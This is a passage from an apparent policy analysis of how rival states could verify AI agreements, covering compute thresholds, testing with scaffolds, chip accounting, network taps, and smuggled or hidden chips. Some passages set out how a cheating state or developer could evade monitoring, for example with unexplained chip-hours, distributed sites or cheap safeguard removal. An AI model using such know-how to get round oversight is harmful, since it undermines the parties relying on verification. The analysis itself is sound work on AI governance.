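Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission calls this threshold indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

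A threshold of one third of the original compute can allow large modifications. For DeepSeek-R1, trained with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the average rate assumed earlier, a modifier could use 1,000 chips for more than five weeks and stay below it. For GPT-5, trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the modification alone could use twice the compute at which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

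The attacker imagined by Wallace and colleagues would also stay well under the limit. At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly half of what the rule would allow for a model like R1. Removing safeguards should take much less compute, and adding a new scaffold takes no training compute.

Distillation can also stay below the threshold, because the Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train the model they distil. Several developers could also modify the same model in turn. If three of them each added 30 per cent of the original compute, the total would be 90 per cent, but none would have crossed the threshold unless regulators counted their work together.

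The largest gap for a certificate is that the one-third rule exempts the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says the rule applies only to other companies. Any later changes by the original developer are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. This makes sense in European law, because the original developer already has a provider's duties. But in a deterrence regime the original developer is the main suspect, and a certificate with the same rule would let it retrain the model without limit.

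The Commission wrote the rule to allocate legal duties, not to reassure a hostile government, and it says that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Rivals could agree on a much lower one. In MIRI's draft treaty, the ban on further training of older models starts at 10^23 FLOP, and the million-dollar job above would use seven times that much. Even that threshold would not cover small fine-tuning jobs or any changes to a model's scaffold.

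### Testing for what a model could become

A verifier could leave a safety margin between the certified limit and the level it considers dangerous. Suppose that ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, that 90 per cent was the dangerous level and that the verifier refused to certify any model that scored above 70 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness at maximum effort, so it would have passed, but it reached 98.6 per cent with the other harness. To reject Astra on the Standard harness, the verifier would have needed a limit below 62.7 per cent, or below 17.5 per cent if it had tested at low effort. With margins that wide, the verifier would probably deny certificates to many harmless models.

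Developers are vague about the safety margins they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25 per cent for its treatment of improvements after training. The developer had promised to account for the uncertainty but had not said how large its safety buffer was. According to the review, such improvements are much larger in reasoning models, because users can often increase capability by using more compute on each answer.

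A better approach is to try hard to draw out a model's abilities before certifying it. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight model should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. Governments could afford this. Testing each of the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, with a seven-figure computing budget per model, would cost $50 million to $1 billion, plus the experts' wages.

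Such a test has to include good scaffolds as well as further training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models to do without a scaffold what a model of the same size could do with one. The trained models performed worse than the scaffolded ones, though larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds could narrow or close the gap. A verifier who fine-tuned a model but tested it without a scaffold could therefore underestimate its capabilities.

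These tests fail when the owner knows a better method than the testers. A foreign verifier would not normally have the developer's best training tools, and a developer that wants a certificate has little reason to supply them. Testers also cannot use scaffolds that have not been invented yet. A certificate based on rigorous testing is worth more than an ordinary one, but these limits mean it still needs an expiry date.

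### Certifying again, and certifying the whole system

The parties could instead require a new certificate after every significant change. Schnurr describes how providers of high-risk systems can avoid repeating the whole assessment each time under European rules. They can submit a plan of expected changes with their original application, and an update that follows the plan will probably not count as a substantial modification. A similar plan could let an AI laboratory correct routine faults without waiting for inspectors.

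His hospital example shows how an approved update can still cause problems. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetics and to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The provider updates the first system under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system was tested on the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. In an AI laboratory, an improved coding model might pass its own review and still make a research system that includes it far more capable.

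Schnurr also points out that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment tied to a particular purpose, so there is no baseline for judging later changes. A deterrence regime would have to create a baseline for every model it covered, and someone would still have to notice the changes. Fingerprints can prompt a review when the weights change, but a new scaffold will go unnoticed unless the owner reports it or an inspector finds it.

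The strongest of these replies is to certify the deployed system, meaning the weights together with their scaffold, tools and limits on reasoning. The verifier would test the combination the owner uses and fingerprint the code as well as the weights. The owner would then need a new certificate after switching scaffolds.

This stops working when the system can extend its own software. In a separate trial, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox, an enclosed space for writing and running programs. The model built new tools for each game, including search programs, models of the rules, and sometimes small libraries of code. A certificate could prohibit systems from writing and running code, but that ability is much of what makes them commercially useful. If the certificate permits it, the system can add software that the verifier never tested.

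Much of the added software is also outside the developer's control. Customers who use a model over the internet can build scaffolds on their own computers, which the verifier cannot access. The developer could still watch for suspicious patterns of use and limit how much each customer uses the model. An open-weight model has no single deployed system to certify, because anyone who has downloaded it can combine it with any software.

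## Certifying the use of declared chips instead of software

Software can be copied, modified or improved with better algorithms, so one reply to the sceptic is to certify what a site's chips do instead. A certificate would state that the chips at a named site did only permitted work during a stated period, and it would lapse unless new evidence kept arriving.

AI developers mainly need chips, data and algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical. Nobody can send a chip over the internet or duplicate it like a file. Few companies can make advanced chips, and inspectors can count the ones in a building. Chips also use a lot of power, and 10,000 H100s can draw about 7 megawatts before cooling. Harack and colleagues expect chips to remain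 important however AI methods change, because every AI system needs hardware and specialised chips perform far better. However, they note that the best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose tracking chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or stored data and algorithms, which take up too little space. They limit their proposal to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because monitoring smaller projects would be more intrusive and require more precise methods.

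### How much each threat still depends on chips

A thief can copy weights without AI chips but needs chips to run the copies. A hacking campaign might need only the 250 to 5,000 chips estimated earlier for ten thousand copies, and monitoring large sites would not help much against a campaign that small. An intelligence recursion would probably need far more chips. A million copies would take between 25,000 and 500,000, plus others for experiments. Monitoring chips is therefore more effective against a thief who wants to overtake the leading developers than against one who wants to cause damage.

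Better algorithms are a harder case because they reduce the number of chips a project needs. Even so, Baker and colleagues observe that frontier development still took thousands of specialised chips after reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 arrived. A state with a better algorithm would also get further by running it on more chips, so a bid for dominance would probably still use many of them. But any given capability gets cheaper over time, and Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep it out of reach indefinitely. They want verification to cover the newest capabilities, so that states can prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

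Of the ways to modify an AI system, large-scale reinforcement learning should show up in a count of chip use, but small fine-tuning jobs and new scaffolds should not. Running a scaffold for automated AI research would use a great many chips, but a count of chip-hours cannot distinguish its inference from inference for ordinary customers.

For this reason, Cankaya considers coarse totals insufficient in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI. The amount of compute used in a training run, or the split of a site's chips between training and inference, reveals little about whether the owner followed detailed rules. Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every run of a model, so that verifiers can check whether each run used an approved model and scaffold for a permitted purpose.

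So the sceptic is partly right. A basic certificate of chip use covers only large projects and doesn't show what they are for. A full certificate still requires the verifier to examine software, but while it is in use and on machines the verifier can monitor. This is still a real improvement on testing a model once and hoping that it stays the same.

### An account of 7.2 million chip-hours

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four claims to confirm:

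- the declared jobs took place as the owner described them
- those jobs obeyed the rules
- the declared chips did no other work on a large scale
- the state has no other large collection of chips

A cheat would target the claim that verifiers check least well, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. The first three claims concern declared chips, and the last concerns chips outside the inventory.

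First, the owner makes an inventory of every AI chip at the site, and inspectors check random samples against it. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers.

The next step, compute accounting, establishes how the chips spent their time. The owner declares each job and the chips it used, and the verifier checks whether the declared jobs explain nearly all the available chip-hours. Take a cluster of 10,000 chips over 30 days:

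| Entry | Calculation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 10,000 chips × 720 hours | 7,200,000 |
| Declared training run | 6,000 chips × 600 hours | 3,600,000 |
| Serving customers | 3,000 chips × 720 hours | 2,160,000 |
| Experiments and tests | 1,200 chips × 720 hours | 864,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 500 chips × 720 hours, on average | 360,000 |
| **Unexplained** | 3 per cent of the available hours | **216,000** |

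The chip numbers in the middle rows need not add up to 10,000, because the 6,000 chips used for the training run become available for other work after 25 days.

The verifier also has to judge whether each job needed the hours claimed for it. Baker and colleagues propose sensors outside the chips that measure power use and other physical quantities. If the chips did a lot of undeclared work, the declared jobs would look unnecessarily slow, the site would use more power than those jobs required, or the detailed pattern of the readings would differ from what the verifier expected. None of these comparisons is exact, so some hours will remain unexplained even at a site that has declared all its work.

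The 216,000 unexplained hours are equivalent to 300 chips working all month. Meta ran 16,384 H100s over 54 days while training Llama 3, according to figures cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). That comes to 21.2 million chip-hours, and the unexplained hours are about 1 per cent of it. A cheat who used every unexplained hour, every month, would need more than eight years to match those 54 days.

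Other comparisons are less comforting. At the average rate assumed throughout, the remainder is 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP a month. The table shows how long it would take at that rate to reach various totals.

| Work | Compute | Time at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP a month |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on further training of older models in MIRI's draft treaty | 10^23 FLOP | 10 days |
| A million dollars' worth of fine-tuning | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 weeks |
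| Ban on new training in the draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (estimate) | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 13 months |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 18 years |

So an account that leaves 3 per cent unexplained would rule out a secret rival to GPT-5 on this cluster, but it could not be used to enforce the draft treaty's thresholds. It also would not rule out large-scale use of a stolen model, since 300 chips could run ten thousand copies at the faster of the two speeds assumed earlier.

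A fixed percentage also becomes more permissive as sites grow:

| Chips | Unexplained compute in 30 days at 3 per cent | Percentage that equals 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 per cent |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.1 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.01 per cent |

With a million chips, the unexplained hours in a single month would slightly exceed the total Meta used in those 54 days. The parties would therefore do better to agree on an absolute allowance for each state than on a percentage for each site. Power meters probably can't realistically measure 0.01 per cent of a huge site's activity, so very large sites would need more precise evidence.

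Algorithmic progress shrinks the allowance too. The unexplained hours on the 10,000-chip cluster come to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the same hours would be enough after three years if efficiency triples annually, or after 17 months if it grows tenfold annually. Reducing the unexplained share from 3 to 0.3 per cent would add two years in the first case and one in the second. Baker and colleagues similarly expect methods that measure chips from outside to work best early in a regime, while a small undeclared fraction is still too little to be dangerous.

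### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

The finer evidence would come from network taps, which copy the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya's design separates recording from checking: the taps record everything, and the verifier later examines a small random sample. It works as follows:

1. Taps copy the traffic on every permitted link into and out of a group of chips.
2. Each tap reduces a stretch of traffic to a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a file of weights. It signs the hash, so that nobody can substitute another, and sends it to the verifier.
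3. The owner keeps the traffic itself on site, together with a log of which job produced it.
4. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner puts the matching data into a secure evaluation environment, a small group of computers with no other connection to the outside.
5. The computers recalculate the hashes to confirm that the owner has supplied the original data. They then re-run the declared jobs and compare the results with the recorded ones.
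6. Screening software checks whether the jobs obeyed the rules.
7. A short verdict leaves the environment. If everything is in order, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The hash commits the owner to the original record, so an owner who does not supply matching data fails the check outright. If the data match but re-running the job gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate.

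Neither state would trust a computer supplied by the other, and Cankaya recommends giving up on building a complex chip that both could trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, the owner, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer. All three computers receive the same data, and the system releases a verdict only if they all produce the same one. Simple optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give the owner a copy of everything the taps send out, so the owner can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

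Harack and colleagues suggest putting the evaluation environment in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya tentatively prefers a small environment inside each monitored site, so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

Re-running a job exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A model given the same question twice can therefore produce different text. Cankaya proposes that the owner record everything that affects rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the job was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. The evaluation computers can then repeat the arithmetic in the same order.

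The number of checks does not have to grow with the site. If a fraction *p* of the recorded jobs break the rules, and a check always recognises a violation, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If the verifier makes 3,000 checks and finds no violations, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the jobs broke the rules. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of those is 17 million. The verifier of a very large site would therefore want many more than 3,000 checks.

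The scheme suits training less well than serving customers. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests by itself, and the questions and answers cross the tapped links in readable form. In a large training run, many thousands of chips exchange huge volumes of numbers, and most of that traffic never reaches the site's outer links. Verifiers could put the whole cluster inside a single monitored boundary or tap the internal links, which is much more expensive. They could also re-run random segments of the training. Baker and colleagues describe this method but warn that it needs further tests to catch fabricated records.

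Taps at the boundary have another limit. Cankaya and colleagues explain that their device would not directly prevent a hidden computation, although it would make the results hard to remove from the site. That may be enough to stop someone from stealing a finished model, but it offers less assurance against an intelligence recursion, because the developer could get much of the benefit by using the results inside the same site. The taps therefore need to be combined with compute accounting to show that the chips had no time for undeclared research.

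Even with a perfect record, the verifier would have to decide what counts as AI research. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is easy, but telling a program that improves AI from one that improves a shop's website requires judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the records inside the evaluation environment. He cites a demonstration in which Claude used power use and other readings to judge whether a machine was training a model or running one, and to estimate the model's size. Judging whether thousands of AI agents are designing their successor is much harder.

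### Keeping the certificate up to date

These records would allow continuous certification, in which the verifier renews a site's certificate from each day's evidence instead of certifying the site for a year after one inspection. A certificate might remain valid for seven days after the last complete day of records. If the taps stopped sending hashes, the verifier would notice at once, and the certificate would lapse within a week without anyone having to prove a breach. The verifier could revoke it sooner if a check failed.

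Such a strict expiry rule would need to tolerate some faults. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's experience to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 10,000-chip cluster would have about five failures a day, or 144 a month, even if nobody cheated. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical error as a violation, but would not deter much if an owner could blame every anomaly on a fault. He wants the parties to measure ordinary error rates beforehand and agree on steps for deciding whether an anomaly was an error or malicious. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and eventually pausing the site temporarily or imposing partial penalties.

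Renewing certificates from daily evidence cuts the interval between inspections to a day or less, but the earlier assumptions also allowed two weeks for analysis and 30 days for governments to decide and act. If automated checks reduced analysis to two days, the whole response would take 33 days instead of 45. That is fast enough to finish before a six-week breakout ends, but not a two-week one. A government could save more time by treating a lapsed certificate as sufficient reason for an inspection, without waiting to learn why it had lapsed.

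The stored records would also let verifiers apply new rules to old work. If the parties lowered a training threshold in June after better algorithms had made smaller runs dangerous, verifiers could identify the models trained since January with compute between the new and old limits, and test them. Without the records, they would have to rely on what each developer chose to disclose. Newer screening software could also find violations that the original software had missed, so a developer who cheated and passed the first check could not be sure of escaping detection later.

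A record of chip use covers a whole period, so it is a good answer to the claim that a certificate describes only one moment. The parties can also reinterpret the record later. It does less for deterrence if they discover a violation too late, because they may learn in June that a state crossed the line in January and have no way to undo the result.

Keeping the data is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's output from 100,000 chips would fill about 1,260 petabytes and cost roughly €22.5 million to store, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre of that size. They chose inefficient data formats for this estimate and think better ones could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

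### What exists and what is only designed

No government could have bought this system when these proposals appeared, between July 2025 and sometime in 2026. Many of the parts existed in other industries, but nobody had assembled them or tested them against a hostile state.

| Part | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Inspections and tamper-evident cameras, as in nuclear safeguards | Reliable histories for chips already in use |
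| Sensors for compute accounting | Power meters and other simple instruments | A dependable way to work out chip use from their readings |
| Network taps | Commercial devices, 60 of which record trading traffic at the Deutsche Börse stock exchange in Frankfurt | A version that can withstand a hostile state |
| Exact re-running | Research software that does this for a small model | A fast version for the largest models |
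| Secure evaluation environment | Systems that analyse nuclear warheads and release only a simple result | A design that both states accept, and a working example |

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. They thought developers might design, build and install devices outside the chips within several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace enough of the old ones. They also said the cost and difficulty of deploying network devices at scale remained open questions.

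Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, were hopeful about the eventual result. They interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they had identified. But they expected that, until researchers made substantial progress, a determined state could probably defeat the technical measures. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would need less preparation, although their reliability was unclear. They called their report a working paper, and it had not yet gone through formal peer review.

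They were particularly doubtful about the security features already inside AI chips. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is the main reason to prefer separate devices that a verifier can add to existing sites.

By April 2026, the tap had a detailed design but was still a concept. Cankaya and colleagues expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. They named exact re-running as the main remaining problem, because without it AI models' outputs could carry a significant amount of hidden information past the tap.

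Cankaya's later working paper sets targets for the complete system. Installation should take weeks or months, and the equipment should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has shown that the design can meet these targets. At $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, the racks at a site with 100,000 chips would cost about $5.6 billion, so the ideal budget would be under $56 million. Under the pessimistic estimate, storing a year's data would use much of that. The taps also depend on resource accounting, and the paper's section on it rests partly on research that had not yet been published.

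Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, are a possible alternative to the evaluation environment. They work for small language models but are slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Since a verifier needs to check only samples, he calculates that 100 chips devoted to such proofs could check a fleet of 200,000 well enough to limit violations to 0.028 per cent. Proofs for a model a hundred times larger would take about ten times as long, if proving time keeps growing with model size as it has so far.

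Five years of serious effort from July 2025 would end in July 2030. That is about two years after the median date Kokotajlo gave in early 2026 for the full automation of coding. And serious effort had hardly begun. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024, about the price of a single rack of chips, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025. A crash programme might be much faster, since the devices outside the chips need no scientific breakthrough, but testing whether they can resist a great power is hard to speed up. A certificate issued in the next year or two would probably have to rely on inventories, rough accounts of chip use and interviews.

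### Moving the red line back to chip production

If verifiers cannot yet reliably see what chips are doing, rivals could draw the red line earlier, which is the argument for MIRI's preferred lines at the production of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres. A verifier at that stage does not have to decide whether an AI agent is doing research or ordinary programming. Rivals also get warning sooner, because a state that has just gathered forbidden chips still has to install them, train a model and start a recursion.

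The line could not forbid chip production outright. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone expected to ship between 1.5 million and 2 million H100s in 2024, and most of those chips do ordinary commercial work. A mild version would require manufacturers to register every advanced chip and deliver it only to monitored sites. Owners could still use as many as they liked, so the public would lose little, but the verifier would eventually have to check what the chips were doing. A strict version would cap the number of chips that anyone could make or gather in one place. That would slow dangerous projects without close monitoring of their software, but it would also slow medical research and everything else that uses the same chips.

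MIRI accepts this delay in the benefits of advanced AI as a drawback. Baker and colleagues also describe limits on chip production as a costly way to gain time. The amount of time gained depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that a project has a hundredth of the effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) it needs for a dangerous model. If its training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the project reaches the dangerous level in 22 months. If a cap freezes its training compute, the project takes 4.2 years to reach that level through better algorithms alone.

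| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute frozen | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 22 months | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 15 months | 2 years | 9 months |

Two more years could be enough time to finish the verification system, and anyone who thinks a recursion is close and dangerous would probably consider that worth a delay in other uses of AI. The case for the delay is much weaker if it gains only nine months.

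An earlier red line also makes sabotage harder to justify. A state that buys too many chips has not yet threatened anyone's survival, and its reasons may be innocent, as in Arnold's example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. Its rivals would therefore struggle to convince anyone that they would attack over a breach. A milder response would be to cut off supply. The supply chain spans several countries, and if suppliers agreed to withhold chips or the machines that make them, they could stop the state's stockpile from growing without damaging anything. That would be closer to export control than to MAIM, but a government could do it on weaker evidence.

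None of this covers the chips that manufacturers have already sold. Baker and colleagues think verifiers could trace the locations and owners of many of them. Until they do, limiting new production leaves the existing chips in place, and better algorithms let those chips do more every year.

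## Whether hidden chips defeat the compute reply

A certificate for a data centre covers only the chips its owner has declared. If a state opens ten data centres to inspectors and secretly trains a forbidden model in an eleventh, all ten certificates can still be accurate. Monitoring declared chips therefore reassures a rival only if the undeclared ones are too few to train such a model.

### How many hidden chips would be too many

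Hidden chips are too few if they cannot produce a decisive advantage before rivals find them, so the number needed depends on the breakout time. The table uses the same average speed per chip as before and assumes, in the hider's favor, that hidden chips work together as well as they would in one building.

| Hidden chips | Work done in six months | Time to match DeepSeek-R1's training | Time to match GPT-5's training |
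|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 months | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 28 hours | 19 days |
| 500,000 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 hours | 4 days |

Even 1,000 hidden chips are too many for a treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP, because they could exceed that limit in a month. MAIM can tolerate more, since a state that secretly matches GPT-5 gains no lead over rivals who passed that level long ago. To get ahead, a hidden project has to outpace declared projects that may have hundreds of times as many chips.

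An intelligence recursion might need fewer chips than that comparison suggests. Even at the slower serving speed assumed earlier, 500,000 chips could run a million copies of an expert-level model. But that would leave no chips for experiments, so the danger depends on how far AI research can progress without running any.

### What smuggling reveals about China's stock

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100.) The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing.

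The range used to be wider. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presented Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, and about 1.9 million including smuggled chips. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world total would grow from about 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That growth path implies a world total of about 19 million at the end of 2025. China would have held a tenth of that, and the smuggled chips would have made up 3 or 4 per cent. The world total is a forecast, and China's total is disputed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does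 China Have?* calls the question unanswered and approaches it in two ways, by counting chips from every source and by working out how many China's AI models would need.

A smuggled chip is not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted chips in the procurement contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes over six and a half months. Beijing could choose to declare those chips, since they were in Chinese records even though they had left American ones.

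Uncertainty about how many chips were smuggled is a bigger problem for a verifier. Suppose China had signed an agreement at the end of 2025 and declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That declaration would be complete if smuggling was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but would leave out about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it was at the top. American analysts could not have used sales records to tell which was true, and 1.3 million is more than twice the largest hidden stock in the table above.

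Tracing individual shipments does not narrow the range much. A later analysis by C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 a chip, roughly what the universities paid, that is about 450 chips. Adding the 56 in the contracts brings the total to less than 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. These records are good evidence of how chips travel but of little use for estimating how many do.

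Enforcement also has gaps. In July 2026, C4ADS listed unresolved screening requirements for overseas chip factories, resale through third parties outside China, and the lack of a permanent legal framework for the controls. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, told Congress in written testimony that enforcement relies heavily on criminal prosecution, which is slow and needs strong proof. He recommended using civil penalties more. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted.

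A verifier would need something similar for every chip. Scher and Thiergart describe verifying a chip's location by timing its responses to servers in known places. This would require new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but only at sites they knew about.

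### When a state makes its own chips

Sales records are useful to a verifier because the buyer doesn't control the seller. If China bought all its advanced chips from abroad, the United States and its allies could count them as they left the factory, without Beijing's permission. Every chip China makes itself weakens that check, because only China, the country being verified, has a complete record of those chips.

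For now, the foreign chokepoint still exists. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, concludes that China cannot yet make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants because of weaknesses in manufacturing equipment. China depends on foreign suppliers for lithography tools, which print circuits onto silicon, and for other equipment. It spent $38 billion with foreign toolmakers in 2024. The committee wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress this dependence, but the spending would be hard to explain if Chinese tools were good enough.

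Those purchases also build the capacity that will eventually make the chokepoint less useful. Suppose Chinese factories came to produce a million H100-equivalents a year, and the state declared 95 per cent of them. The remaining 50,000 a year would add up to half a million in a decade, and no foreign seller would have a record of any of them. Records of tool sales would still help verifiers estimate how much the factories could produce, but the estimate could easily be wrong by 5 per cent.

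Closing that gap requires inspectors inside the factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists factory inspections among the methods that require the suspected state's consent, unlike satellites or customs data, which a rival can use alone. Advanced factories are few and hard to hide, so inspections should be fairly easy to carry out once both sides agree. But the United States would probably have to admit Chinese inspectors to its own suppliers in return, and if the agreement came late, inspectors would have to reconstruct years of earlier production.

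### Looking for hidden sites

Verifiers can also look for sites running hidden chips. Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten verification methods and concluded that none is foolproof, though several together could cover each other's weaknesses. The table shows the main options for undeclared sites.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, customs and financial records | Chips that no declared site can account for | Misses smuggled and home-made chips |
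| Satellite images | Large data centres and their construction | Cannot show what is indoors |
| Power use | The approximate size of a large site | Too coarse for small ones |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any breach | Depends on people willing to talk |
| Intelligence | Almost any breach | Other states cannot easily check it |

The most detailed public test of satellite monitoring is *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. It examined a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Large sites have recognisable cooling equipment, electrical substations and rows of backup generators, and images taken over months show how fast they grow. At both sites, the images contradicted some of what the companies had announced.

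FAS recommends satellite images as one layer of verification among several. Its study examined two sites that were already public, so it shows that satellites can check a known data centre, but not that they can find a secret one. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings and lack a clear signature. Excluding cooling, 10,000 H100s need about 7 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt site could hold about 70,000. Half a million H100s in one place would need about 350 megawatts and would be conspicuous. If they were divided among 100 sites, each site would need about 3.5 megawatts, far below the range the study concentrates on.

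Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, expect it to be more reliable to track chips than to search for buildings, although they would do both. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and new training methods let several sites act as one, so finding a single building might reveal only a small part of a project. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would restrict, and they come from a narrow supply chain. China would erode that last advantage by making its own chips.

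People may be the best source of information about chips that are already missing from the records. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among the ways to rule out hidden data centres, and treat satellite images as only a supplement. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.

A hidden project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. If each insider had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 100 insiders would have a 10 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 1,000 insiders a 63 per cent chance. In practice these chances are not independent, since a state can select the most loyal people and intimidate all of them at once. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because a state might stop its employees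 from contacting inspectors on their own initiative. Automation would help a cheating state by reducing the number of people who need to know.

### Training across many small sites

A hidden project divided among small sites has to train its models over the links between those sites. Nobody has publicly done this near frontier scale. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model. If a frontier run takes as much compute as GPT-5 did, the decentralised run used about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 64 chips in one room could do in a month. Even that run used specialised AI chips. The article also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

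That makes a secret frontier run on home computers very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a secret run by a government with 100 sites of 5,000 AI chips each. Developers who can use one huge data centre have had little reason to put up with slow links, but an agreement that banned large secret runs would give them a reason. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres.

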